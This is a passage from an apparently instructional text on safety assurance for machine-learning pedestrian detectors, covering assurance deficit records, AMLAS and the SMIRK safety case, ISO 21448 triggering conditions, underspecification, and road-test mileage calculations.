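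Kläs and Vollmer's classes suggest evidence most directly, because each has its own measurement. They also give some idea of who should act: model fit falls to the people who train the model, much of data quality to those responsible for the sensors, and scope compliance to those who define and monitor the operating conditions. But they have no class for labels or requirements, which raise some of the most serious doubts about a pedestrian detector. Fraunhofer's scheme has room for both, and its timing dimension helps identify who is responsible, but it requires four entries for every doubt, two of which can change when the developers choose another model or learn something new.

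Burton and Herd's classification seems the best choice for locating a source of uncertainty in the assurance argument, because they designed their classes and their argument to fit together. The classes also help identify who should act, because different people usually write the requirements, prepare the data and train the model. A team that needs more detail can subdivide the classes using a finer list, such as the seven factors that Czarnecki and Salay identify for perception.

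However, the class leads only to a branch of the argument, and the writer still has to find the right claim point. Burton and Herd treat the unclear meaning of "pedestrian" as a weakness in an asserted solution, namely the evidence offered for the definition of the input space. In his talk on the same work, Burton uses the same example for an asserted context. Both placements are defensible, but if the scheme's author can put one doubt in two places, two engineers in the same company will probably place it differently. Gansch and Adee, Burton and Herd, and Kläs all support their classes with reasoning and examples, but none reports testing whether different people classify the same doubts the same way.

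A reasonable approach is to classify each uncertainty by where it arises, as Burton and Herd do, and then note what information would reduce it and for which model. The misaligned camera goes under observations. In their argument, the quality of sensor readings is an assumption about the surrounding system, so the record belongs on a link to context, and the vehicle's maintenance team can supply the evidence. The bicycle needs two records because whoever writes the requirements must decide who counts as a pedestrian, and the labelling team must find the images that break the new rule.

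## Turning a source of uncertainty into a recorded deficit

Assigning a doubt to a class such as "observations" identifies roughly which branch of the safety argument it belongs to. Someone still has to write down what is missing, in a form that a colleague can act on a year later. No single publication gives a complete procedure for this, so the seven steps below combine several sources, mostly the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues and the framework of Burton and Herd.

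### The seven steps

1. Name the source of the doubt. Burton and Herd's classes serve for this: the environment, the observations or the technical system.
2. Find the assertion it weakens. The candidates are Hawkins and colleagues' assurance claim points. It helps to suppose that the worst is true and see which link in the argument breaks.
3. Say whether that assertion is a context, a solution or an inference. The three types come from Hawkins and colleagues, and Burton and Herd apply them to machine learning.
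4. State the gap as something nobody knows. This follows from the 2011 definition of a deficit as a knowledge gap.
5. Say what finding would count against the assertion. Hawkins and colleagues call such a finding counter-evidence.
6. Say what would close the gap. Both papers propose remedies, and Burton and Herd give them a column in a table.
7. Name an owner and a review trigger. The owner is an addition, since neither paper has a field for one. The trigger adapts Burton and Herd's "outer loop", in which observations from the road that contradict an assumption send developers back to the argument.

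Review can also justify easing restrictions. University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* describes teams that limit a system's use at first and relax the limits as they learn more about it.

People are most likely to skip step 5, because they have to imagine their own argument failing. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice and proposes a method that looks for ways a system may not be safe. Such a search could go on forever, but the 2011 paper points out that a list of deficits narrows it, because counter-evidence can only turn up where nobody has looked yet.

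### Burton and Herd's table for pedestrian recognition

Burton and Herd illustrate their analysis with a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Their table has five rows, given here in simpler words. "Unfamiliar inputs" are inputs unlike the data used in development, which Burton and Herd call "out-of-distribution". The levels come from Dow.

| Claim | Assertion | Issue | Severity | Improvement |
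|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input space is well enough defined | Solution | Incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is | Potentially severe, possibly ignorance (level 4) | Detect all obstacles; restrict the environment; keep observing during use |
| The derived safety requirements are complete and consistent | Inference | The required properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause harm | Level 3 | Safety analysis based on measured performance |
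| Design measures sufficiently limit the effect of remaining weaknesses | Context | Unfamiliar inputs are hard to define | As in the first row, and the network is hard to interpret | As in the first row |
| The same claim | Solution | It is hard to determine how well the detection of unfamiliar inputs works | Limited confidence at levels 3 and 4 | Dedicated tests, including synthetic images |
| The same claim | Inference | The effect of unfamiliar inputs on the failure rate is uncertain | Severe | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

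The table covers steps 2, 3 and 6 well. The severity column is less consistent, because two rows give only a level, not how serious the doubt is. Most of the issues are also worded as difficulties, such as "hard to define", so an engineer may not learn from them what to find out.

The second row shows what the remaining steps add. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have turned "notice pedestrians in time" into two measurable requirements, one on the error rate and one on how much the output can change when they add noise to the image. The source of uncertainty is the technical system, since the developers don't fully understand how the model fails. The gap is that nobody knows whether a component could meet both requirements and still cause a collision. For example, it might be correct on 99% of images but make all its errors on consecutive images of a pedestrian in the vehicle's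 path.

Counter-evidence would be a simulated drive in which the component meets both requirements but the vehicle hits someone. The developers can look for it by tracing how the errors they have already measured affect the vehicle's behaviour, which is the kind of safety analysis Burton and Herd recommend. A safety engineer could be responsible for the record and reopen it whenever testers find a new kind of error. More testing against the two existing requirements would not close this gap.

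### One filter, three deficits

The last three rows all concern an out-of-distribution detector, a filter that flags unfamiliar inputs so that the rest of the vehicle can stop relying on the model's answer. Burton and Herd find a separate weakness in each type of assertion, where a hurried engineer might write only one record, "filter not fully validated".

The asserted context is that unfamiliar inputs will occur on the road and will affect safety. To know this, the developers need a definition of a familiar input, and they cannot be confident in one while their description of the input space is incomplete. The deficit is that nobody knows whether the images the developers count as familiar are the ones on which the model can be trusted. A run of errors on images that meet the definition would be counter-evidence.

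The asserted solution is that experiments show the filter works. Here the deficit is that nobody knows what share of unfamiliar images it would catch in traffic. Such images are rare, so developers test with synthetic ones, and the filter may find these easier. Counter-evidence would be a markedly lower catch rate on real images. (A later section takes up the theoretical limits of such filters.)

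The asserted inference is that catching unfamiliar inputs lowers the failure rate enough to matter. Burton and Herd note how hard it is to show what caused a particular error. The detector in the running example made 70 errors in 10,000 images. Suppose the filter catches 90% of errors on unfamiliar images and the vehicle handles every flagged image safely. If 60 of the 70 errors were on unfamiliar images, 16 errors would remain. If only 20 were, 52 would remain, although the filter would still catch 90% of the errors on unfamiliar images. The deficit is that nobody has counted how many of the 70 errors were on unfamiliar images.

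These three gaps need different work, and closing one leaves the others open. For example, even a well-run experiment on the filter's catch rate does not measure how many errors unfamiliar images cause.

### A complete record for the running example

The shortage of wheelchair users in the pedestrian detector's data belongs at ACP1, the inference from a low error rate and a quick response to acceptable safety, rather than at ACP3, where a weakness in the test report would be recorded. The test had 10 images with a wheelchair user in the vehicle's path, and the detector recognised all 10. If it had missed all of them, the recorded error rate would have risen only from 0.7% to 0.8%. The claim of less than 1% would still have looked sound, even though the detector would have been unsafe for wheelchair users.

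| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Observations: the training and test images contain very few wheelchair users |
| Assertion | ACP1: an error rate below 1% and a quick enough response make the component acceptably safe |
| Type | Asserted inference |
| Gap | Nobody knows how often the detector misses a wheelchair user in the vehicle's path under the described conditions. Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. |
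| Counter-evidence | A miss rate above 1% for wheelchair users |
| What would close the gap | A test on 299 new images, each from a separate encounter with a wheelchair user. If the detector misses none, the 95% upper bound is just under 1%. |
| Owner | The head of test data, who can commission the images |
| Review trigger | Retraining, a new camera, or a report from the road of a missed wheelchair user; otherwise the next release |

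The encounters must be separate because 299 frames from one video of one person would be nearly the same image 299 times. A single miss would leave the upper bound at about 1.6%, and the team would have to test further or improve the model.

Writing the record also exposes a decision the developers had avoided, which is how many misses to allow for a particular group of people. The original argument sets no such limit, so somebody has to choose the 1% limit. If the detector passes, the result belongs in the safety argument as a new sub-claim about wheelchair users. The record does not settle whether the team could release the detector before running the test.

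### Where AMLAS leaves room for deficits

The most detailed published method for machine-learning safety cases is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the scope, deriving the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce documents and results, then insert them into a template for that part of the safety argument.

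None of the documents in the first five stages is a list of deficits, though some come close. In the first stage, Paterson and colleagues say it may be appropriate to write confidence arguments for the descriptions of the system and its environment, but they leave these out of the template for clarity. The data stage has a log for issues that arise while developers collect images. In the verification stage, testers gather difficult images with "an adversarial mindset", which amounts to a search for counter-evidence, but the template has no place to record the counter-evidence they have yet to look for.

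Their worked example, a component that detects stop signs on British roads, shows how a gap can go unrecorded. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones, which satisfies the requirement that the data contain every relevant combination of conditions. But nobody has shown that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic data can fail to match the operating environment, and they require an additional argument for it. In the AMLAS template, the developers can report the shortage as solved, but there is no separate field for the new doubt.

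An earlier version of the method has the same limitation. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, places six assurance claim points on the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the two datasets and the verification evidence. Its template for a confidence argument lists desirable properties, such as balanced data, and the activities that achieve them. In one example, people pushing bicycles have caused failures before, so the developers check that the training set has enough images of them. This check is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how often the trained model still fails on such people. The 2011 template, by contrast, includes explicit claims about deficits.

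A team that only fills in the AMLAS templates can finish without recording anything it doesn't know. AMLAS users could fix this without changing the stages, by attaching deficit records to the claim points they already have.

### What the SMIRK safety case records

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to it and publishes the entire safety case, with 34 documents and other items of evidence. A radar finds objects ahead, a neural network decides from the camera image whether each is a pedestrian, and a filter rejects detections that look unlike the training data. The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian.

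The nearest thing to a deficit log is the erroneous behaviour log, which AMLAS requires for the deployment stage. It has three main entries: the network does worse on partly hidden pedestrians, it does worse on distant children, and the filter is unreliable at close range. The developers therefore switched the filter off for objects less than 10 metres away. They use the log in the safety argument as context for the claim that the design copes with predicted errors. The entries are useful, but they mostly describe defects the developers had already measured rather than things that were still unknown.

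The test results show a problem that is not recorded in the log. Within 80 metres on the verification images, the filter cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Subtracting the published figures shows that all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres and that 2,546 of them were adult men. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose only from 74 to 87. In the developers' own earlier tests, on different images, the filter added 10 misses of men.

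SMIRK still met its requirements with the filter, missing 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres when up to 7% was allowed. The deficit is that the developers do not appear to know why the filter rejects these men. One or two simulated figures might account for nearly all the rejections, or the filter might wrongly reject people wearing some kind of clothing that is common on real roads. Because SMIRK does not brake when the filter rejects a pedestrian, not knowing the cause weakens the inference that the system stays within its requirements when the filter is added. Sorting the 2,546 images by figure and clothing would be an easy first step towards resolving the deficit.

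Borg and colleagues openly discuss two other limits that weaken the evidence for the safety argument, but the argument itself mentions neither. The simulated scenes contain only what the developers added, so the network has been exposed to very few kinds of object that are not pedestrians. The developers also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every simple shape another, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The project deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find these omissions, which few companies do.

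### Deficits and defeaters

Some safety engineers record doubts as defeaters instead. A defeater is a stated reason why an assertion may be false or its support may fail. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building assurance cases.

Deficits and defeaters are easy to confuse because the same worry can produce both. "Nobody knows how often the detector misses wheelchair users" is a deficit. "The detector misses wheelchair users because it relies on a person's height" is a defeater, which may be true or false. If the team runs its test and the detector misses 30 of 299, the deficit closes because the team now knows that the miss rate is about 10%, but the defeater looks more plausible. If the detector misses none, the deficit also closes, and the defeater becomes much less plausible.

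Closing a deficit therefore does not always strengthen the argument. Anyone who counts closed records to track progress should also count how many closed with evidence against the claim. A defeater belongs in the counter-evidence field, because a specific suspicion usually suggests a better test than a general gap does. Without a recorded deficit, though, a team could refute the suspicion about height and forget that it had never measured the miss rate.

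### How records go wrong

Probably the most common mistake is to record a class of uncertainty, such as "epistemic uncertainty about pedestrians", instead of a specific gap in knowledge. The University of York's guidance equates assurance deficits with gaps in knowledge and calls these epistemic uncertainty, so the word "epistemic" applies to every deficit and cannot distinguish one record from another. The mistake becomes visible at step 5, where the writer cannot name any finding that would count against the assertion. Replacing the class with a sentence that begins "Nobody knows how often" or "Nobody has checked whether" usually fixes it.

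A record that covers several assertions, such as "Filter not fully validated", is harder to spot because each part of it may be correct. The sign is that one piece of evidence would settle only part of the record, or that two people would each have to own half. In practice, such records stay open for years, or someone closes them after the first successful test. The remedy is to split the record until each new record contains a single assertion, even if the same measure then appears in three places.

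Other records describe a gap that no observation could close. For example, "The training data may not contain every situation on the road" is true of every dataset. Step 5 is easy, since any new situation that causes an error would count as counter-evidence. The record fails at step 6, because the sentence would still be true after adding another million images. Part of the concern can often become a narrower record, for example about low sun or wheelchair users. The remainder goes into the general entry for conditions that nobody has thought of, with "cannot be closed" in the sixth field and a review trigger such as an unexplained error on the road. That entry remains accurate as long as nobody marks it as resolved.

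## Incomplete specifications and triggering conditions under ISO 21448

A pedestrian detector can miss a person standing against a low sun even though the camera, computer and software work as their designers intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for hazards of this kind. Its terms help the writer of a deficit record separate a weakness in the component from the condition on the road that exposes it.

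### Harm without a fault

The older ISO 26262 series of standards covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe (ISO, 2022). ISO 21448 is for functions where this assumption may be false. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in what engineers specified or in what the technology can do.

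ISO concedes that these weaknesses could count as systematic faults, but the measures against them are different. Engineers can find a programming error by comparing the software with its specification. They would find nothing wrong that way with a detector that meets its 1% limit but still misses people in low sun. To find that weakness, they have to compare both the detector and its specification with what happens on the road.

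The standard applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse but includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city.

### From a weak component to an accident

ISO describes a chain of cause and effect, which looks like this for the pedestrian detector:

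1. Functional insufficiency: the detector is poor at recognising people who appear only as dark outlines.
2. Triggering condition: the sun is low behind a pedestrian.
3. Output insufficiency: the detector answers "no" although the pedestrian is in the vehicle's path.
4. Hazardous behaviour: the vehicle does not brake. ISO uses this term only for the vehicle as a whole.
5. Harm: the vehicle hits the pedestrian because nobody reacts in time.

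A detector error need not lead to hazardous behaviour if another sensor detects the pedestrian. ISO 21448 calls the detector's weakness a single-point insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only in combination with another insufficiency. Suppose the camera misses 12% of pedestrians in low sun and a radar misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in 1.2% of cases. If the radar misses only people whom the camera also misses, the figure is 10%. A safety argument that relies on the radar therefore adds an asserted inference, which has an assurance deficit if nobody has measured how often both sensors miss the same person.

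The driver is another possible safeguard. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway assistant steers incorrectly under one triggering condition, while another condition prevents a camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. In the running example, a single condition could defeat two safeguards, because a low sun ahead dazzles both the driver and the camera.

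### Insufficient specification and insufficient performance

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance. In one of ISO's examples, the specification is insufficient because it leaves out an uncommon road sign, which the system then cannot handle. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor.

Low sun can involve both an incomplete specification and a technical limit. The developers of the pedestrian detector restricted its use to "daylight" without mentioning the position of the sun, and the camera may lose detail when it faces the sun. Revising the description of the operating conditions can correct the omission, but only a better camera or another sensor will restore the lost detail.

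### The semantic gap

Burton and Herd connect incomplete specifications with the semantic gap, a term they take from Bergenhem and colleagues for the "gap between intended and specified functionality". A specification has to be explicit, but intentions are broad and partly unspoken. Burton and Herd give three reasons for the gap: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system's interactions with people and other machines are too, and developers give the system decisions that people used to make, although it lacks a human understanding of context.

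The running example has such a gap. The component decides whether a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. When a child on the kerb is about to run after a ball, the child is not in the path yet, so "no" is correct and would pass a test. A careful driver would already be slowing down. The developers presumably wanted the vehicle to do the same, but they never wrote that requirement.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* lists questions left open by even a simple requirement, "detect a pedestrian in the road". Engineers have to decide who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the component must detect one, and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate. They can settle each question once someone asks it, but they cannot be sure they have thought of every question, and their answers can go out of date when streets or traffic change.

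### Training data as an implicit specification

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers supply labelled images, and these training data take the place of a detailed specification. Burton and Herd therefore treat gaps in a dataset as a form of insufficient specification.

A dataset used as a specification defines the right answer only for the images it contains. Suppose the sun lights every pedestrian in the training images from the front. One model could learn to recognise people by their outlines, and another by their faces, hands and clothing. Both would fit the training data and could score equally well on test images from the same recordings. Only the model that uses outlines would be likely to recognise a person with a low sun behind them.

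Reviewers are also less likely to notice the omission in a dataset than in a written specification. They may see that a specification has no clause about glare, but they have little chance of noticing that a set of 100,000 photographs has none taken in glare, unless a list of the expected conditions already exists.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If such models behave differently elsewhere, developers cannot tell from the held-out data which one they have.

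They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also took BiT, a larger classifier that had already had its initial training on a huge image collection, and completed its training 30 times with different seeds and starting values. All 80 models learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

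The researchers then used two stress tests. One consists of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at the most severe level. The other, ObjectNet, has new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
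|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A model's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged images, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Average scores don't show all of the variation between models. On average, two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

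A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of changing a vehicle's camera. Ten models that detected diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for the last part of their training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the extra variation came from the smaller sample of new-camera images (287, against 3,712 in the ordinary test) and found this unlikely (p = 0.007).

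Underspecification explains only the differences between models. All 50 ResNet-50 models did badly on pixelated images, and their average loss of 56 percentage points is far larger than the spread between them. The shared loss is usually the more urgent problem for a safety engineer. The spread matters when developers retrain a model, because they can't assume that the new version will pass the stress tests the old one passed.

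The models also date from 2020, so the percentages are no guide to a current pedestrian detector. The method is less dated, since any team able to train its model several times can repeat it. But agreement between the retrained models would not prove them right, as Brando and colleagues' illustration with scarce data showed.

### The deficits that follow

For the pedestrian detector, these problems produce at least three assurance deficits:

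- At ACP2, an asserted context, nobody has checked whether "daylight" includes conditions in which the detector behaves very differently. A much higher miss rate at one position of the sun would be counter-evidence.
- At ACP1, an asserted inference, nobody has checked whether a vehicle is acceptably safe if it responds only to people already in its path. Counter-evidence would be a simulated child who steps off the kerb too late for the vehicle to stop, although it could have stopped if it had slowed down earlier.
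- Also at ACP1, nobody knows whether two versions of the detector with the same error rate are equally safe. Two versions that both score 0.7% but differ greatly in low sun would be counter-evidence.

A larger test of the same kind would not close any of these gaps. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that an ordinary test does not guarantee, but this helps only with behaviour that someone has thought to require.

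### Four groups of scenarios

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses at noon, and tests show that the detector copes | A pedestrian is half hidden by a parked van, and tests show that the detector often fails |
| Unknown | A new style of street lamp that nobody considered has no effect on the detector | The sun is low behind a pedestrian, and nobody has noticed that this causes misses |

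Burton and Herd describe the task as finding as many triggering conditions as possible, so that engineers can make them safe, while leaving as few hazardous ones as possible undiscovered. Low sun starts in the bottom right of the table, as an undiscovered hazardous condition. It moves up when somebody discovers it, and left if the developers then make it safe.

### Low sun, from discovery to record

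Suppose a test driver reports that the vehicle braked late for a woman crossing the street with the low sun behind her. Under ISO 21448, low sun is only a potential triggering condition at this stage, because the woman's dark coat or an oncoming car might equally have caused the error.

The team should write its records now, before anyone has run a test. The report raises two doubts about different assertions, so each needs its own record.

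| Field | How common the condition is | How the detector copes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Environment: the position of the sun | Technical system: the detector's response to people against the light |
| Assertion | ACP2: the description of the operating conditions fits the vehicle's actual use | ACP1: an error rate below 1% and a quick enough response make the component acceptably safe |
| Type | Asserted context | Asserted inference |
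| Gap | Nobody knows how often the vehicle meets a pedestrian with a low sun behind them | Nobody knows how often the detector misses such a pedestrian |
| Counter-evidence | A share above 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians, which would call for a separate entry in the description | A miss rate above 1% |
| What would close the gap | A year of recorded drives, with the sun's position calculated for each encounter | Staged crossings with the sun behind the pedestrian |
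| Owner | The author of the description | The head of testing |
| Review trigger | A new city or new hours of use | Retraining or a new camera |

The team itself chose the 0.1% and 1% limits. The second record belongs at ACP1 because, as with the earlier record about wheelchair users, a high miss rate in a rare condition hardly changes the overall error rate.

The engineers then stage 200 crossings with a low sun behind the pedestrian and another 200 with the same people on the same streets and the sun behind the vehicle. The detector misses the pedestrian in 24 of the first 200 crossings and in one of the second 200. A low sun behind the pedestrian is therefore a triggering condition, with a miss rate of 12% and a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 17%.

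To find the underlying insufficiency, the engineers show the 24 images to people who were not at the crossings. If these people can see the pedestrian, the camera has recorded enough information and the model has failed to use it, so more training images may help. If they see only glare, retraining will not help, and the vehicle needs a better camera or another sensor. Suppose they find the pedestrian in 22 of the 24 images. This suggests that the insufficiency is in the model.

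In the year of recordings, 1% of encounters with pedestrians have a low sun behind the person. Low sun therefore makes the detector miss someone in about 0.01 × 12%, or 0.12%, of all encounters. Either record can close with evidence against the safety argument, and the team then has a defect to correct.

The options in ISO 21448 include modifying the system, restricting its use and handing control to the driver. Handing over control would be a poor choice here because the sun would be in the driver's eyes too. A speed restriction is easier here than for most conditions because the vehicle can calculate the sun's position from the date, time, place and direction of travel. Retraining on low-sun images might remove the weakness altogether, but it would also require a new record, because nobody would know whether the new version still copes with everything the old one handled well.

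### What can be assessed once a condition is known

The 0.12% figure could be obtained only because someone had already identified the condition. Engineers can't stage an unknown condition in a test or count how often it occurs, and ISO 21448 treats evaluating known scenarios and evaluating unknown scenarios as separate tasks.

About unknown conditions, a team can only make claims that describe its search. "We analysed a full year of recordings from three cities, and the last 50,000 kilometres revealed no new triggering condition" is a claim that a reviewer can check. "No unknown triggering conditions remain" is not. A deficit record for unknown conditions should therefore list what the team searched and how, and which places, seasons and methods it left out. (Estimates of how much remains undiscovered need further assumptions, which a later section examines.)

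In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) propose a way to quantify all four groups of scenarios. They count a scenario as known if it meets the assumptions of the safety contract and as unknown if it does not. They then estimate how likely the system is to meet its guarantees in each case. The argument therefore covers what happens when an assumption fails, which many arguments omit.

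However, the method counts a condition as "unknown" when it breaks the detector's assumptions, whether or not people know about it. Low sun in dry daylight meets the pedestrian detector's assumptions, so a miss there would count as known and hazardous even before anyone had noticed it. Night breaks the assumptions, so it would count as unknown even though the developers deliberately excluded it. The resulting numbers therefore do not measure how many triggering conditions remain undiscovered.

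### How far a vehicle must drive without a collision

Road testing can put an upper bound on the combined risk from known and unknown conditions, because a collision counts whatever its cause. In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the level of risk that counts as reasonable, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. The validation target is the result developers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a long drive without hazardous behaviour.

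Suppose the criterion is an average of at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. If collisions happen at random and at a constant rate, a vehicle with an average of m kilometres between them has a probability of e^(−d/m) of driving d kilometres without one. For 95% confidence, a vehicle that only just meets the criterion must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−d/m) = 0.05, so d = m × ln 20 = 3.85 million × 2.996 ≈ 11.5 million kilometres

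Rounding 2.996 to 3 gives 11.55 million kilometres, which is why the answer sometimes appears as 11.6 million. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would need about two years and four months to cover this distance. A test planned to allow for one collision requires about 18.3 million kilometres, and one planned to allow for two requires about 24.2 million.

A vehicle that meets the criterion can also fail the test. One that averages 7.7 million kilometres between collisions, twice the required average, has only a 22% chance of completing the drive without a collision. To have a 95% chance, it would need to average about 225 million kilometres between collisions. A collision during the test is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle fails the criterion.

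The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The collision rate stays constant, and one collision does not make another more or less likely.
- The test resembles later use in its streets, traffic, weather and seasons.
- The vehicle and its software do not change. After retraining, the count starts again at zero unless the developers can show that the earlier kilometres still apply. D'Amour and colleagues' results make that harder to show.
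- Testers record every collision, and no safety driver prevents one by taking over. If safety drivers do intervene, somebody has to judge which interventions prevented a collision.

The second assumption is the weakest for unknown conditions. A fleet that drove 11.5 million kilometres between May and August would have met very little low sun during commuting hours. The distance and confidence level would be correct for summer driving, but they would not support a claim about November.

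### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 21448 covers machine learning but gives little detail on how to develop a model. The publicly available specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both ISO 21448 and the ISO 26262 series to vehicle parts that use artificial intelligence. It also applies to some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses artificial intelligence to improve performance.

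The document includes a model of how errors arise in these systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on building an assurance argument and re-evaluating it while the vehicles are in use. Its most useful addition for dealing with implicit specifications is a life cycle for datasets. Developers analyse the safety risks in a dataset, write requirements for it, and then check the images against those requirements. For example, a requirement for images with a low sun behind the pedestrian would put one part of the implicit specification in writing, so a reviewer could check it.

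ISO sets out principles for a safety argument specific to each project. It considers it impossible to prescribe detailed properties that would make a system safe enough, because the uses of artificial intelligence vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Good deficit records are therefore more important, since a team cannot rely on a completed checklist to show that its component is safe. ISO leaves hazard analysis to the other vehicle standards and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

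### Current editions and revisions

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current as of October 2026, but ISO began revising it in October 2025. Study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026. ISO has so far not changed the wording of the scope, but the definitions could still change.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is also still current, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. ISO dropped its plans to publish two further parts as PAS documents and is preparing a new ISO 8800 series instead. It plans a first part on vocabulary and a second on general requirements and the safety life cycle. Work began in June 2026 on two accompanying reports, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive uses and the other on methods and metrics for evaluating safety.

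ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, so anyone citing it should first check its status in ISO's catalogue. A deficit record that uses terms from any of these documents should give the edition, because a later edition may define "triggering condition" or "functional insufficiency" differently.

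## Uncertainty in machine-learning perception for automated driving

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the surroundings. The vehicle standards contain little guidance on what to measure in a learned perception component. Czarnecki and Salay's position paper, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2018), names seven factors that make the component's output uncertain and suggests a measure for each. It leaves the safety argument to later work.

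### Perception as a kind of measurement

Czarnecki and Salay start from how engineers report physical measurements. Nobody knows the exact length of a steel bar, so the international *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* treats accuracy, or closeness to the true value, as a qualitative idea. Engineers instead look for every source of random and systematic error, then report the spread of values that could reasonably be the length. They correct any bias they find, but some doubt about the correction remains.

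On this view, perception measures the state of the road. The pedestrian detector's 99.3% test accuracy helps developers estimate how far to trust its outputs in traffic, but they also have to consider the quality of the test images and how well these represent the road. The accuracy figure describes only the test, so a statement of uncertainty should also cover these factors.

The analogy is weaker for yes-or-no questions. In staged crossings, engineers know whether somebody is in the vehicle's path, so they can calculate exactly how often the detector was right. The argument still holds for the detector's error rate over all future driving, which they cannot observe.

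### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle whose corners are a concept, such as "pedestrian" with a position, speed and activity; a real-world situation; and the data that cameras and other sensors record. If a woman is standing at the kerb, she is part of the situation, her image is the sensory data, and "pedestrian, standing still" is the correct description under the concept. An algorithm interpreting the image might instead return "pedestrian, walking slowly".

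Describing a learned component requires two such triangles, one for development and one for operation. During development, people choose a limited set of situations to represent the concept, record them, label the recordings and train a model on them. In operation, the model interprets unlabelled recordings of new situations. Each of the seven factors is a point in these triangles where information can be lost or where development and operation can differ.

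### The seven factors

Conceptual uncertainty arises when people can interpret a concept, such as "pedestrian", differently. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition doesn't settle whether someone standing astride a stopped bicycle is a rider. To assess the uncertainty, experts can review the definition, or the team can count how often labellers disagree. The count can understate the uncertainty, because labellers who share a wrong interpretation will agree.

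Coverage of development scenarios is the degree to which the training and test situations represent the concept and the operational design domain. To assess coverage, labellers add tags such as "rain" or "crouching" to images, and the team counts the images with each tag. This method finds shortages only in conditions that somebody thought to tag. For untagged conditions, Czarnecki and Salay call for extensive data collection in the field.

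The scene can also cause uncertainty, for example when a parked van hides all of a pedestrian except one foot. Czarnecki's 2019 talk *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* lists surrogate measures for this uncertainty, including distance, the share of a person that is hidden, lighting and crowding. Developers can check how test accuracy changes with each measure. Czarnecki's group built an artificial dataset called ProcSy for studies of this kind. Still, two people who are equally hidden can differ in how hard they are to recognise if one's face is visible and only the other's sleeve is.

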